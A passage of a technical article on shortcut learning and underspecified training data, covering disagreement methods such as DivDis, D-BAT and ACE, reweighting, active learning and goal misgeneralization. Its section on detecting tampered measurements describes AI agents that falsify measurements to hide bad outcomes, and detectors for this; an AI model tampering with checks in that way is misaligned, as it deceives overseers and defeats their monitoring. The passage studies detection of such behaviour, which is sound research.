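$$-\alpha \ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

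The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models' answers differ, and α sets the weight given to disagreement. If the first model classifies by the face and the target images are all mixed, the second has to match the first on aligned images and differ from it on mixed ones, which only the word rule does. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for two yes-or-no attributes, assuming the target data contain the attributes in new combinations.

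D-BAT depends on the first model clearly favoring one label for each mixed image. If the first model assigns a probability of 50%, the expression inside the logarithm is one half whatever $p_2$ is, so the term doesn't push the second model toward either label. Training both models together might avoid this, but the researchers found it unstable.

ACE, which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, asks the models to disagree on only some of the target images. With two models, it works in repeated rounds:

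1. For each target image, multiply the first model's probability of "positive" by the second model's probability of "negative". Do the same with the labels swapped.
2. Pick the images with the highest scores in each direction. A setting called the lower bound fixes how many. With 1,000 images and a bound of 0.1, ACE picks 50 in each direction.
3. Train the models on these images as if the conflicting answers were the correct labels, along with the ordinary labelled data.

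Suppose the first model gives a smiling face marked SAD an 80% probability of being positive and the second gives it 40%. The image's score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An aligned image with probabilities of 95% and 93% scores 0.07. The mixed image therefore ranks first, and training moves its two probabilities towards 100% and 0%. Images that ACE doesn't pick add nothing to the loss, so the models can still agree on them. The bound starts at zero and rises during training.

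The procedure enlarges an existing difference between the two models. If they start out identical, the score is highest where both are near 50%, so ACE begins with the images they are least sure about, which may not be the mixed ones. In Madras and colleagues' tests on celebrity photographs, low confidence didn't identify the mixed images for two of the four pairs of attributes.

### The mix rate

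The mix rate is the share of target inputs for which the rules give different answers. For the faces and words, it is the share of mixed images. The three methods make different assumptions about this rate.

The table shows each method's disagreement term (leaving out α) for the pair of models a user would want, one that follows the face and one that follows the word. Both models are 99% confident in every answer, and each attribute value occurs in half of the target images. The columns use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

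| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 3.53 | 0.02 | 3.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 2.95 | 0.02 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Where the number is above the lowest in its column, training can reduce it by moving away from the right pair. At a mix rate of 1, for example, the word rule gives the opposite answer to the face rule on every target image, which DivDis penalises. At a mix rate of 0.1, D-BAT penalises the right pair because the two rules agree on nine images in ten.

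Daniels and colleagues prove that, in general, the right pair has the lowest possible loss under DivDis only if the rules are independent on the target data, and under D-BAT only if the mix rate is 1. Under ACE, it has the lowest possible loss whenever each kind of mixed image is at least as common as the bound assumes. They point out that this property is necessary but not sufficient. Training with no disagreement term also has this property, because the right pair has zero loss, but two copies of the face rule have zero loss too.

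The mix rate of 0.5 for DivDis holds when at least one attribute is evenly split. If 30% of target faces smile and 60% of the words are HAPPY, independence requires a mix rate of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. In one set of celebrity photographs that Daniels and colleagues used, with hair colour and gender as the attributes, the figure was about 0.75.

For D-BAT, a small α limits the harm. Suppose the first model is certain about an aligned image, and the labelled and target sets are equally large. The probability of the correct label that minimises the second model's total loss is

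$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha(1 - r)}$$

where *r* is the mix rate. With *r* = 0.5, this is 67% for α = 1 and 95% for α = 0.1. According to Daniels and colleagues, the developers of D-BAT found values between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective.

### Results when the correlation is complete

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. They kept only the training pictures where bird and background matched, and used the original validation set, which includes pictures where they don't match, as unlabelled target data. They made similar versions of the CelebA photographs and of MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" go with the label "contradiction". The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO is an earlier method that gives extra weight to the groups where a model does worst.

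| Task and matching attribute | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth, lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Sentence pairs, negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

Group DRO's low scores are unsurprising because it had no exceptions to give weight to. An ordinary ensemble of two networks is a better comparison, and it scored 34.8% on the birds. Using target labels to pick the better of the two networks raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis also used target labels to pick a head, but its score of 82.4% also depended on having a good head to pick.

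According to Daniels and colleagues, about half of the target pictures in this version of Waterbirds are mixed. Bird type and background are independent at that rate, so the test came close to ideal conditions for DivDis.

On the birds and one set of celebrity photographs, Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two other ways of using labels from the target data. One adds the newly labelled images to the training set, and the other uses them to retrain a network's last layer. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either method did with 128. It had also trained on the unlabelled target images, which the other two didn't use, so part of its advantage may come from that extra data.

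Shah and colleagues' work on simplicity bias used pictures that each joined a digit to a photograph. DivDis reached just over 75% accuracy on target pictures, where the photograph determined the label and the digit varied independently. Ordinary training, Group DRO and another reweighting method reached at most 50%. One of Shah and colleagues' networks reached 95% when it trained on the photographs alone, so the DivDis model had probably only partly learned to classify the photographs.

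D-BAT scored similarly on pictures of this kind. Pagliardini and colleagues also ran tests in which the unlabelled images differed from the test images. For the joined pictures, for instance, the unlabelled photographs showed frogs and cats, while the test photographs showed cars and trucks. The table gives accuracy on test images for the better of two models.

| Task, with the shortcut in brackets | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
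|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (colour) | 12% or 27% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Clothing (joined digit) | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Cars and trucks (joined digit) | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The two figures for ordinary training on coloured digits come from versions with ten and five classes. The unlabelled images don't have to match the test images exactly, but the third row shows a large loss when the intended attribute is hard to learn.

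DivDis made little difference on the chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, raising the AUC for pneumothorax cases without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. Those data contain many exceptions to the link between drain and disease, so the task is less ambiguous than the others.

### Confidence after disagreement

When two models follow different attributes, their average predicted probability on mixed cases is close to 50%, which is appropriate because the training labels fit both attributes. Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether D-BAT also lowers confidence on unfamiliar images in general. They trained ensembles of four networks on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, used the other five as the unlabelled data, and tested the networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs from a hundred classes.

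An ordinary ensemble's confidence was above 0.9 on many of these photographs, while the D-BAT ensemble's was below 0.7 on most of them. The D-BAT ensemble's accuracy on the five training classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble. The D-BAT networks had been trained to disagree on photographs of other objects. The result therefore shows that their disagreement extended to new kinds of object, but it doesn't measure confidence on mixed cases.

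### ACE across mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six completely correlated datasets, varying the mix rate of the target data from 0.1 to 1. They measured how well each pair of models recovered both rules, such as bird type and background. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but poorly below that. DivDis did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both got worse further from those values.

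This mostly agrees with the proofs, but with a bound of 0.1, ACE lost accuracy as the mix rate rose, even though the bound still held. A low bound never forces the models to disagree on an aligned image, but it probably leaves too many mixed images unused. A user therefore needs a bound close to the true mix rate, not just one below it.

The mix rate of unlabelled data is unknown, but ACE's loss can help estimate it. As long as the bound is below the true rate, the models can keep the loss low by disagreeing only on mixed images. If the bound is above the true rate, they must also disagree on aligned images, which conflicts with the labelled data, so the loss on held-out data should rise. Daniels and colleagues looked for this rise by running ACE with many bounds on four image datasets. The rise was clear on the two synthetic datasets and less clear on the two more realistic ones. They chose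 their cut-off using the known mix rates and test results, so the cut-off still needs to be tested on new data.

They also ran the methods on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, whose training set includes a few mixed pictures:

| Method | Accuracy on bird type | Accuracy on background | Worst-group accuracy on bird type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |
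| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |

ACE's clearest advantage is in finding the background rule. Its lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the spread between DivDis runs.

The older methods also did much worse here than in their developers' own tests. Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of at least 81.0% for DivDis on this dataset, and Pagliardini and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT. Tuning may explain some of the difference, since Daniels and colleagues chose settings without target labels, while the 81.0% comes from settings chosen with them.

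Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two of the ACE paper's six authors, work at Aligned AI, which paid for part of the research. The paper describes the method as "patent pending". These financial interests don't make the results wrong, but a comparison by researchers with no stake in any of the methods would be more convincing.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models that judge whether an AI agent has done its job. Several measurements indicate the outcome, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted training data, but in the rest of the data the agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. Two rules fit the trusted data, "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good", and they give different answers when the agent has tampered with the measurements. Friedl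 and colleagues' agent that judges computer code has the same structure.

Tampering occurs only when the outcome is bad, so ACE had to train for disagreement in only one direction. About 10% of the untrusted cases were false positives, and the researchers used a bound of 0.1. They scored each method by its AUC for separating real successes from fake ones, averaged over eight runs. The best method, which looks for cases where the measurements contradict one another, scored 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on a task about generated stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamond task but not on the story task. On both tasks, ACE did better than DivDis, which did better than two simple baselines.

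The best method works only if failed tampering leaves some measurements in conflict with others. ACE doesn't use such conflicts, so it might still help with an agent whose tampering never produces them. These experiments didn't include such an agent.

### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI released the images of faces and words with *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, a post published by July 2022. The labelled set contains only images in which the expression matches the word. A second, unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and word, and developers can vary its mix rate. A method must return two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. The validation set contains the four combinations in equal numbers.

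The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers. Scores of 75% or lower mean little, because two classifiers that both used the word rule would score 75% by getting every word and half of the expressions right. The benchmark's two targets are the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate and the average score for mix rates from 0 to 30%.

The post compares DivDis, which works best near a mix rate of 50%, with Aligned AI's own method, then unpublished. The best results it reports are 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over the range. Low mix rates matter in practice because mixed cases may be rare when a system first encounters them. According to a footnote, the eventual aim is to detect the ambiguity from a single image.

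One reader objected that the benchmark tests clustering more than generalisation. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups by appearance, then use the labelled images to identify the two aligned groups. If each classifier must label exactly one of the other two groups positive, the only possible classifiers are the face rule and the word rule. The reader meant this procedure to illustrate the objection and didn't expect it to win.

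The objection has some force, because every kind of image the two classifiers face at validation was already in the unlabelled set. Daniels and colleagues themselves argue that ACE works by moving the boundaries between labels into regions with few images, which is an assumption about clusters. But images can cluster by age, hair or lighting as well as by expression, and the labels help by restricting the search to groupings that fit them. The benchmark's makers replied that they meant it as a toy model of a tool that monitors systems after release and alerts engineers when two attributes that had always matched start to differ.

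Another reader asked what would stop a contestant from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only the faces and the other only the words. The makers answered that this would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of the attributes. The first reader agreed, but added that a customer buying a safety product would want its developers to use such knowledge.

### Looking for more than two rules

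With a red or blue frame as a third attribute, two models aren't enough to cover all three attributes. D-BAT's second model can even learn a rule that no person would consider. If the first model follows the face, the second disagrees with it most by giving the opposite answer whenever the word or the frame doesn't match the face. That rule follows neither the word nor the frame.

Teney and colleagues note that methods which learn only two models would do badly on data with four useful attributes. They search for several "understandings" of one dataset by comparing how models respond to small changes in the input. The input gradient of a model is a list of how much its score would change if each input number changed slightly. For two models with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the penalty is

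$$\cos^2(g_1, g_2) = \frac{(g_1 \cdot g_2)^2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2\,\lVert g_2\rVert^2}$$

In the two-weight model of faces and words, the input gradient is the pair of weights. A model that uses only the face has the gradient (1, 0) and one that uses only the word has (0, 1), so the penalty for this pair is zero. The face rule and its reverse have the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their penalty is 1. This approach therefore excludes a rule's exact opposite. It computes the penalty on the labelled images, so it doesn't need mixed ones.

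Real images have thousands of input numbers, so two models can satisfy the first penalty by responding differently to changes in isolated pixels. Such changes hardly ever occur in photographs, so the models can still give the same answer to every real picture. To prevent this, Teney and colleagues add a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary. They learn these directions from unlabelled images, ideally ones like those the model will be used on. In one example, three of their models gave the same answers to most questions about pictures but relied on different parts of the pictures. The researchers warn that some of the rules found this way may make no sense to a person.

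Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with an earlier gradient method by Teney and others on collages of four small images, any one of which was enough to determine the label. The table shows the best accuracy any of the trained models reached for each attribute, where guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
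| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Gradient method, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient method, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |

Even with the correct number of heads, DivDis barely found the photographs. The gradient method did better on the original collages with up to 96 models, but each model needed a separate network. On collages with twice the width and height, 16 of its models found only the digits, while DivDis gave results similar to those in the table.

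Lee and colleagues say that using the right number of heads is crucial. A developer who doesn't know which attributes match the labels won't know how many heads to use. Extra heads help somewhat. On a toy problem with points on a plane, 20 heads covered the whole range of straight lines that separated the labelled points. But the number of rules that fit grows extremely fast with the number of matching attributes, so no practical set of heads could cover them all.

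### Generated images

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need unlabelled images that combine the attributes in ways the training images don't. If the target set has no such images, the models can disagree only by getting some of the images wrong. A developer may not have any, for example before a product is in use.

In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on drawn objects and on faces whose attributes were completely correlated. Diffusion models learn to create images by removing noise step by step. The trained models still produced combinations absent from the training images, such as new pairings of colour and shape. The researchers then trained 100 networks on each dataset to disagree on the generated images.

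Without a disagreement term, every network again followed colour or ethnicity. The table shows how many of the 100 networks followed another attribute when trained with each of two disagreement terms, with results for both generated images and real mixed images. One term is adapted from DivDis, and the other (KL) rewards any difference between the networks' probabilities.

| Data and disagreement term | Followed another attribute, real images | Followed another attribute, generated images | Accuracy on aligned images, generated images |
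|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, DivDis | 9% | 6% | 90% |
| Objects, KL | 32% | 25% | 62% |
| Faces, DivDis | 8% | 2% | 89% |
| Faces, KL | 41% | 46% | 59% |

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that generated images work about as well as real ones. That seems fair for the KL term, but as well as changing which attributes the networks followed, it lowered their accuracy on faces to 59%, from 93% with ordinary training. With only two classes, 59% is not far above guessing. The count assigns every network to the attribute that best explains its answers, so even a network that had learned almost nothing would count as following one. With the DivDis term, accuracy stayed near 90%, but only a few networks changed which attribute they followed.

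The new combinations come from the diffusion model's inductive bias, since the training images contain none of them. A diffusion model could also fail to separate two attributes that matter, and a developer with no mixed images to compare against might not notice.

### Disagreement over irrelevant attributes

The reversed model that follows the face on dark photographs and contradicts it on bright ones is easy to exclude. But suppose that all the labelled photographs were taken indoors and half of the target photographs outdoors. If one model follows the face everywhere, a second model that follows it indoors and contradicts it outdoors is not easy to exclude.

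These two agree on half of the target photographs. If smiles are equally common indoors and outdoors, and half of all the faces smile, their answers are statistically independent, so DivDis does not penalize them. At a mix rate of 0.5, D-BAT's term is the same for this pair as for the face rule and the word rule, and ACE can pick outdoor photographs instead of mixed ones. Two models can therefore satisfy all three objectives without either learning the word.

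Whether this happens depends on which of the two second rules is easier to learn. Reversing an answer outdoors requires a network to combine two attributes, so it would probably use a large, clear word instead, but it might not use a subtle attribute. Pagliardini and colleagues report that D-BAT fails when telling the labelled data from the unlabelled data is easier than learning a new attribute. Daniels and colleagues describe disagreement over unrelated features as a basic limitation of ACE. They suggest penalising the network for representing labelled and target images differently, which would make "outdoors" harder for it to use, but they leave this to future work.

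A few labels can expose the problem after training. If two models disagree on an image, a single label for it will always match one of them, even if both learned the wrong rule. If the labellers meant the word, the face model and its outdoor reverse would each label about half of the outdoor photographs correctly at a mix rate of 0.5. Labels for eight of these photographs would usually show that neither model is reliable, whereas a model that had learned the word would get all eight right.

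## Adding the information that the data lack

Labeling one mixed image can provide information that thousands of aligned images lack. If the only candidates are the face rule and the word rule, one label for a smiling face marked SAD is enough to choose between them. If the "both" and "either" rules are also candidates, a positive label for that image would rule out the word rule and "both", but leave the face rule and "either". Those two rules give different labels to an unsmiling face marked HAPPY, so the developer needs two labels, one for each combination missing from the data.

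The difference grows as more attributes match the labels. Suppose exactly one of *k* attributes determines the label. A developer can pick an image in which half of the attributes have their positive-class values and the other half have their negative-class values. Labeling that image rules out half of the candidates, and repeating this among the remaining candidates identifies the attribute after log₂ *k* labels, rounded up. If any rule is possible, a label in one cell gives no information about the other cells, so the developer needs a label for each of the 2^*k* − 2 empty cells.

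| Correlated attributes | Labels needed if one attribute decides | Labels needed if any rule is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 8 | 3 | 254 |

These minimums assume correct labels and well-chosen images. If one label in ten is wrong, a single label moves even odds to 9 to 1, and a second that agrees moves them to 81 to 1. Finding the images can take more work than labelling them. A developer who already suspects that the model relies on the word can make a mixed image by writing SAD across a smiling face. If a developer instead labels images at random and one in a hundred is mixed, it takes 100 labels on average to reach a mixed image, and 300 to get one from each of two equally common mixed cells.

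### Why a few mixed images may not be enough

A label that would let an ideal learner identify the rule may have little effect on a network. Suppose 10,000 training images include ten mixed ones, five from each cell, and the labels follow the word. An untrained network gives every image a probability near 50%, so the mixed images contribute 0.1% of the total loss. Early training therefore mostly strengthens the network's reliance on whichever attribute is easier to learn. If that is the face, the network may reach 99.3% confidence on aligned images and 98.2% confidence in the wrong label on mixed ones, as in the earlier example with *a* = 3. Each mixed image then has a loss of 4.0, and the ten together contribute 37% of the total.

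The two-weight model could lower that loss only by shifting weight from the face to the word. A large network can instead memorise the ten images and keep the face rule for everything else. *FairDropout* (2025) reports this kind of overfitting on CelebA, where networks did much worse on new images from rare groups than on training images from the same groups. In the usual CelebA hair-colour task, blond men make up 1% of the training faces.

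Networks sometimes do learn from rare examples. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* reports that one to three images were enough for a network to learn a pattern of random noise that covered the whole image, though networks generally learned small patterns less easily. But no other training image contradicted those patterns, whereas a mixed image contradicts a shortcut that works on thousands of others. The result may also help to explain memorisation, since a network that can learn a pattern from one image can probably also use an accidental detail to recognise a mixed image.

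### Giving rare images more weight

Reweighting methods make the exceptions count for more. Group DRO divides the training data into groups by label and attribute, and trains the network to lower the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group *g*. Because it is an average, a group of five mixed images can matter as much as a group of 4,995 aligned ones. Weighting the groups equally would have a similar effect, because each mixed image would then count 999 times as much as an aligned one.

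Group DRO requires someone to record the attribute for each training image. JTT ("just train twice") avoids this requirement by training one network normally, then training a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first network followed a shortcut, many of those examples will be exceptions to it. Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's earlier layers fixed and fits a new final layer to equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes that the network already represents the intended attribute but gives it too little influence on the output.

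That assumption holds better in some tasks than in others. *UNMASK* compared several of these methods on BERT. Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 59% to 72% on toxic comment detection. It didn't help on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, where a method that models the shortcuts separately raised accuracy from 52% to 65%.

All of these methods need exceptions in the training data. When two cells are empty, Group DRO can't compute a loss for them, so the worst group is always an aligned one. JTT has nothing to emphasise if the initial network labels every training example correctly. The UNMASK researchers left JTT out of the toxic-comment task because the error rate, about 3%, was already too low for it to work. Last-layer retraining requires equal numbers of images from each cell, which is impossible when a cell is empty.

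*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tested methods on coloured digits, with one mixed cell empty in the training data and another holding 10% of the images. It reports that Group DRO and methods that reweight or blend existing examples failed on the empty cell. The paper promotes its own method, which acts on the network's embeddings. Any method that labels digits from the empty cell correctly must rely on its inductive bias.

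### Choosing which images to label

If unlabelled images are plentiful, a program can help choose which ones a person should label, an approach called active learning. A common version, uncertainty sampling, trains a model on a few labelled examples, selects the unlabelled images where the model is least confident, retrains once a person has labelled them, and repeats.

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether uncertainty sampling finds the examples that separate competing rules. They compared it with labelling the same number of examples at random. In their version of the bird pictures, 95% of the birds in the training data appeared against the matching background. In the Treeperson photographs, the task was to detect people, and 90% of the training photographs with people also contained a building, while 90%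 of those without people contained a tree. The other two datasets had wildlife photographs from new camera locations and product reviews by new reviewers.

| Dataset | Gain in accuracy over random labelling | Reduction in labels for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
| Wildlife cameras | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
| People, trees and buildings | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
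| Product reviews | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

On the bird task, most of the gain came from pictures where the bird and background didn't match. Accuracy on these rose by 25 points. Active learning had selected these pictures for labeling far more often than random choice would have. Its advantage grew as the researchers raised the share of matching backgrounds from 50% to 95%.

These results come from networks pretrained on large image or text collections. Networks that started from random weights gained nothing from uncertainty sampling and sometimes did worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes both attributes easier to read from the network's internal numbers. Linear decoders identified the combination of bird and background in 40% of pictures from a pretrained network and 31% from an untrained one, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. This gap supports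 the explanation only weakly. Pretraining also did not help with images of tumour tissue or satellite images, which look very different from ordinary photographs.

Fivefold savings seem to be unusual. On general image benchmarks, *Plex* (2022) found that uncertainty sampling with pretrained models needed about 20% to 30% fewer labels than random selection. *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) used a pretrained network only to select images from CIFAR-10, then trained a different network on them from scratch. For the selection method tested, pretraining usually made the results worse. The images most useful for training one network may therefore not be the best for another.

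Uncertainty sampling can also pick the wrong images. In the two-weight model with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the confidence is 98.2% for a smiling face marked SAD and 99.3% for a clear aligned image, so the method would select the smiling face marked SAD first if these were the only kinds of image. If the unlabelled images also include a faint smile marked HAPPY, with the face value at half its usual size, the model's confidence on that image is 94%. The method would then select faint smiles first, and their labels can't separate the face rule from the word rule. For two of the attribute pairs in Madras and colleagues' celebrity photographs, choosing the images on which the model is least confident would probably find mixed ones less often than choosing at random.

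Developers can avoid this by requesting labels for images on which separately trained models disagree, which is how DivDis worked with only a few labels. But Tamkin and colleagues point out that a model can't select examples for labelling if the unlabelled collection doesn't contain them.

### How many combinations are enough

Labels from a few mixed cells may also help with combinations that remain unseen. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), Madan, Henry and colleagues trained networks to recognise both an object's category and the angle it is seen from. One dataset has 15,000 realistic computer-generated pictures of five car models from five ranges of angles, which makes a grid of 25 cells. They held out one cell in each row and column for testing, then trained networks on increasing numbers of the other cells while keeping the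 total number of pictures the same.

If each car appears from only one angle, car and angle are completely correlated, but if each appears from two, the angle alone no longer identifies the car. As the number of car-angle combinations in training grew, accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially, while accuracy on new pictures of the training combinations fell somewhat. Two separate networks, one for the car and one for the angle, did much better on the held-out combinations than one network that learned both. Madan and colleagues attribute this to units in the separate networks that respond to one car from any angle, or to one angle for any car.

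*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) similarly found that adding more images of combinations already in the training set didn't improve performance on unseen ones, but adding new attribute values and new combinations did.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), models learned to draw coloured shapes from training sets that all had about 15,000 images. Models trained on 25% of the shape-colour combinations drew 38.4% of the held-out ones correctly, and models trained on 75% drew all of them correctly. Accuracy levelled off once each shape had appeared in about six colours. The number of combinations in training mattered more than which ones were chosen. At 50% coverage with four shapes and eight colours, five random choices of combinations gave accuracies of 87.5% to 100%, while retraining on the same combinations with different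 seeds gave 68.8% to 100%.

The share of possible cases that the training data must cover depends on the task. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) trained models to answer questions about pictures and planned for its hardest training set to contain 20% of all possible objects. On one dataset, models trained on that share handled unseen objects as well as familiar ones, so the researchers cut it to as little as 1%. They suggest that many of the attributes in that dataset did not matter for answering the questions.

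### Rare levels that separate two goals

The same question arises when an agent's training environment is ambiguous between two goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training levels, the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. The researchers varied the share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the mouse on levels of that kind.

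With ordinary training, the mouse headed for the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The share of levels that separated the goals also had to reach about 10% in a second environment, with keys and chests, and about 1% in a third, with cheese on a dish. Rare levels have so little effect because they barely change the average reward. If one level in 1,000 separates the goals, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so training that stops within 0.1% of the best possible average can produce this agent.

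Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained on levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

In this formula, θ is a level, π is the agent's policy and *V* is its expected reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that searches for high-regret levels therefore finds the levels that separate the goals and uses them more often. The researchers prove that if training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of its minimum, then on any mixture of the levels the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible.

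The regret-based methods worked in the first maze when 1% of levels distinguished the goals, and some worked with fewer. The most advanced method, when given exact regret values, succeeded in all three environments as long as any levels distinguished the goals. The exact values came from a program that solved each level, which is rarely possible outside simple games. When the same method had to estimate regret in the keys-and-chests environment, it did worse than ordinary training.

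Like Group DRO, this approach gives rare exceptions more weight, and it has the same limit. Choosing among existing levels doesn't help if none of them separates the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the method could still succeed if it could edit levels, for example by moving the cheese. But the reward must also be correct in the edited levels, so someone must already have specified the cheese as the goal.

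### What a description is worth

The easiest way to specify a rule may be to state it. The instruction "Label the expression and ignore the word" determines the label in every mixed case without requiring any mixed images, provided the learner understands and follows it. In AmbiBench, an instruction that named the relevant attribute was enough for people and some models.

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures a description's value as the number of extra examples that would reduce a learner's error by the same amount. The paper models a description as a prior over possible tasks, where each task is a list of *d* unknown numbers that a learner must estimate from noisy examples. A description's specificity, *c*, is high if the description leaves little uncertainty about those numbers. Its reliability, *p*, is the probability that it is about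 the right task.

If the learner knows little else and has no examples, a fully reliable description is worth about *c* + *d* + 1 examples. An unreliable one is worth at most about *p*²*d* examples, however specific it is. The table gives values for an ideal Bayesian learner with *d* = 5 and *c* = 100.

| Description | Worth with no examples | Worth after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always about the right task | 106 examples | 103 examples |
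| 90% likely to be about the right task | 4.7 examples | 83.5 examples |
| Right task, but covers only 3 of the 5 numbers | 3.2 examples | 44.0 examples |

The second description becomes more valuable because the examples help to show whether it is about the right task. Completely correlated examples can't do this. Suppose a description of the faces task says that the expression matters, but there is a 10% chance that the description is irrelevant, in which case the face rule and the word rule are equally likely. The learner should be 95% confident that a smiling face marked SAD is positive, and no number of aligned images should change that figure. The description's value also can't be expressed as a number of aligned images, because aligned images never reduce the error on mixed cases.

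Nguyen and colleagues also tested six language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model received a few numbers drawn around an unknown average and had to predict the next one. Some prompts added a description, for example that the average came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. The most specific description was as precise as 36 examples, and by the researchers' measure it gave an ideal learner the equivalent of 34.6 examples.

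Without reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering), no model gained even a third as much. With reasoning, four of the six had almost the same error as the ideal learner. The researchers then told three models that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, which reduced its value for an ideal learner to 5.0 examples. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 gained that much with reasoning but only about one example's worth without it, little more than a learner that never checks the description against the numbers.

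These tasks give the precision and reliability as numbers, which real instructions rarely do. They also require arithmetic, so the advantage of reasoning might be smaller for an instruction such as "ignore the word", which needs no calculation.

### When to ask for clarification

A language model can ask its user what a request means, but it needs some way to tell when an answer would help. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, divide a model's uncertainty into three parts:

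$$H(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(q_{z,\theta})]}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D(q_{z,\theta}\,\|\,q_{\theta})]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D(q_{\theta}\,\|\,q)]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $q_{z,\theta}$ is the probabilities that model θ gives to the possible answers if the question means *z*. Averaging over meanings gives $q_\theta$, and averaging over models as well gives *q*. *H* is entropy and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Residual uncertainty remains after the user explains the question. Specification uncertainty is the part we expect an explanation to remove, and epistemic uncertainty comes from differences between models.

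Suppose someone asks "Did she win the race?" and could mean either of two races. If a model assigns 98% probability to yes for one race and 2% for the other, its total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.86 bits are specification uncertainty and 0.14 are residual. The ensemble whose members gave 98% and 2% had the same figures, but here the predictions differ between meanings of the question instead of between models. The right action is therefore to ask the user which race they mean rather than train another model.

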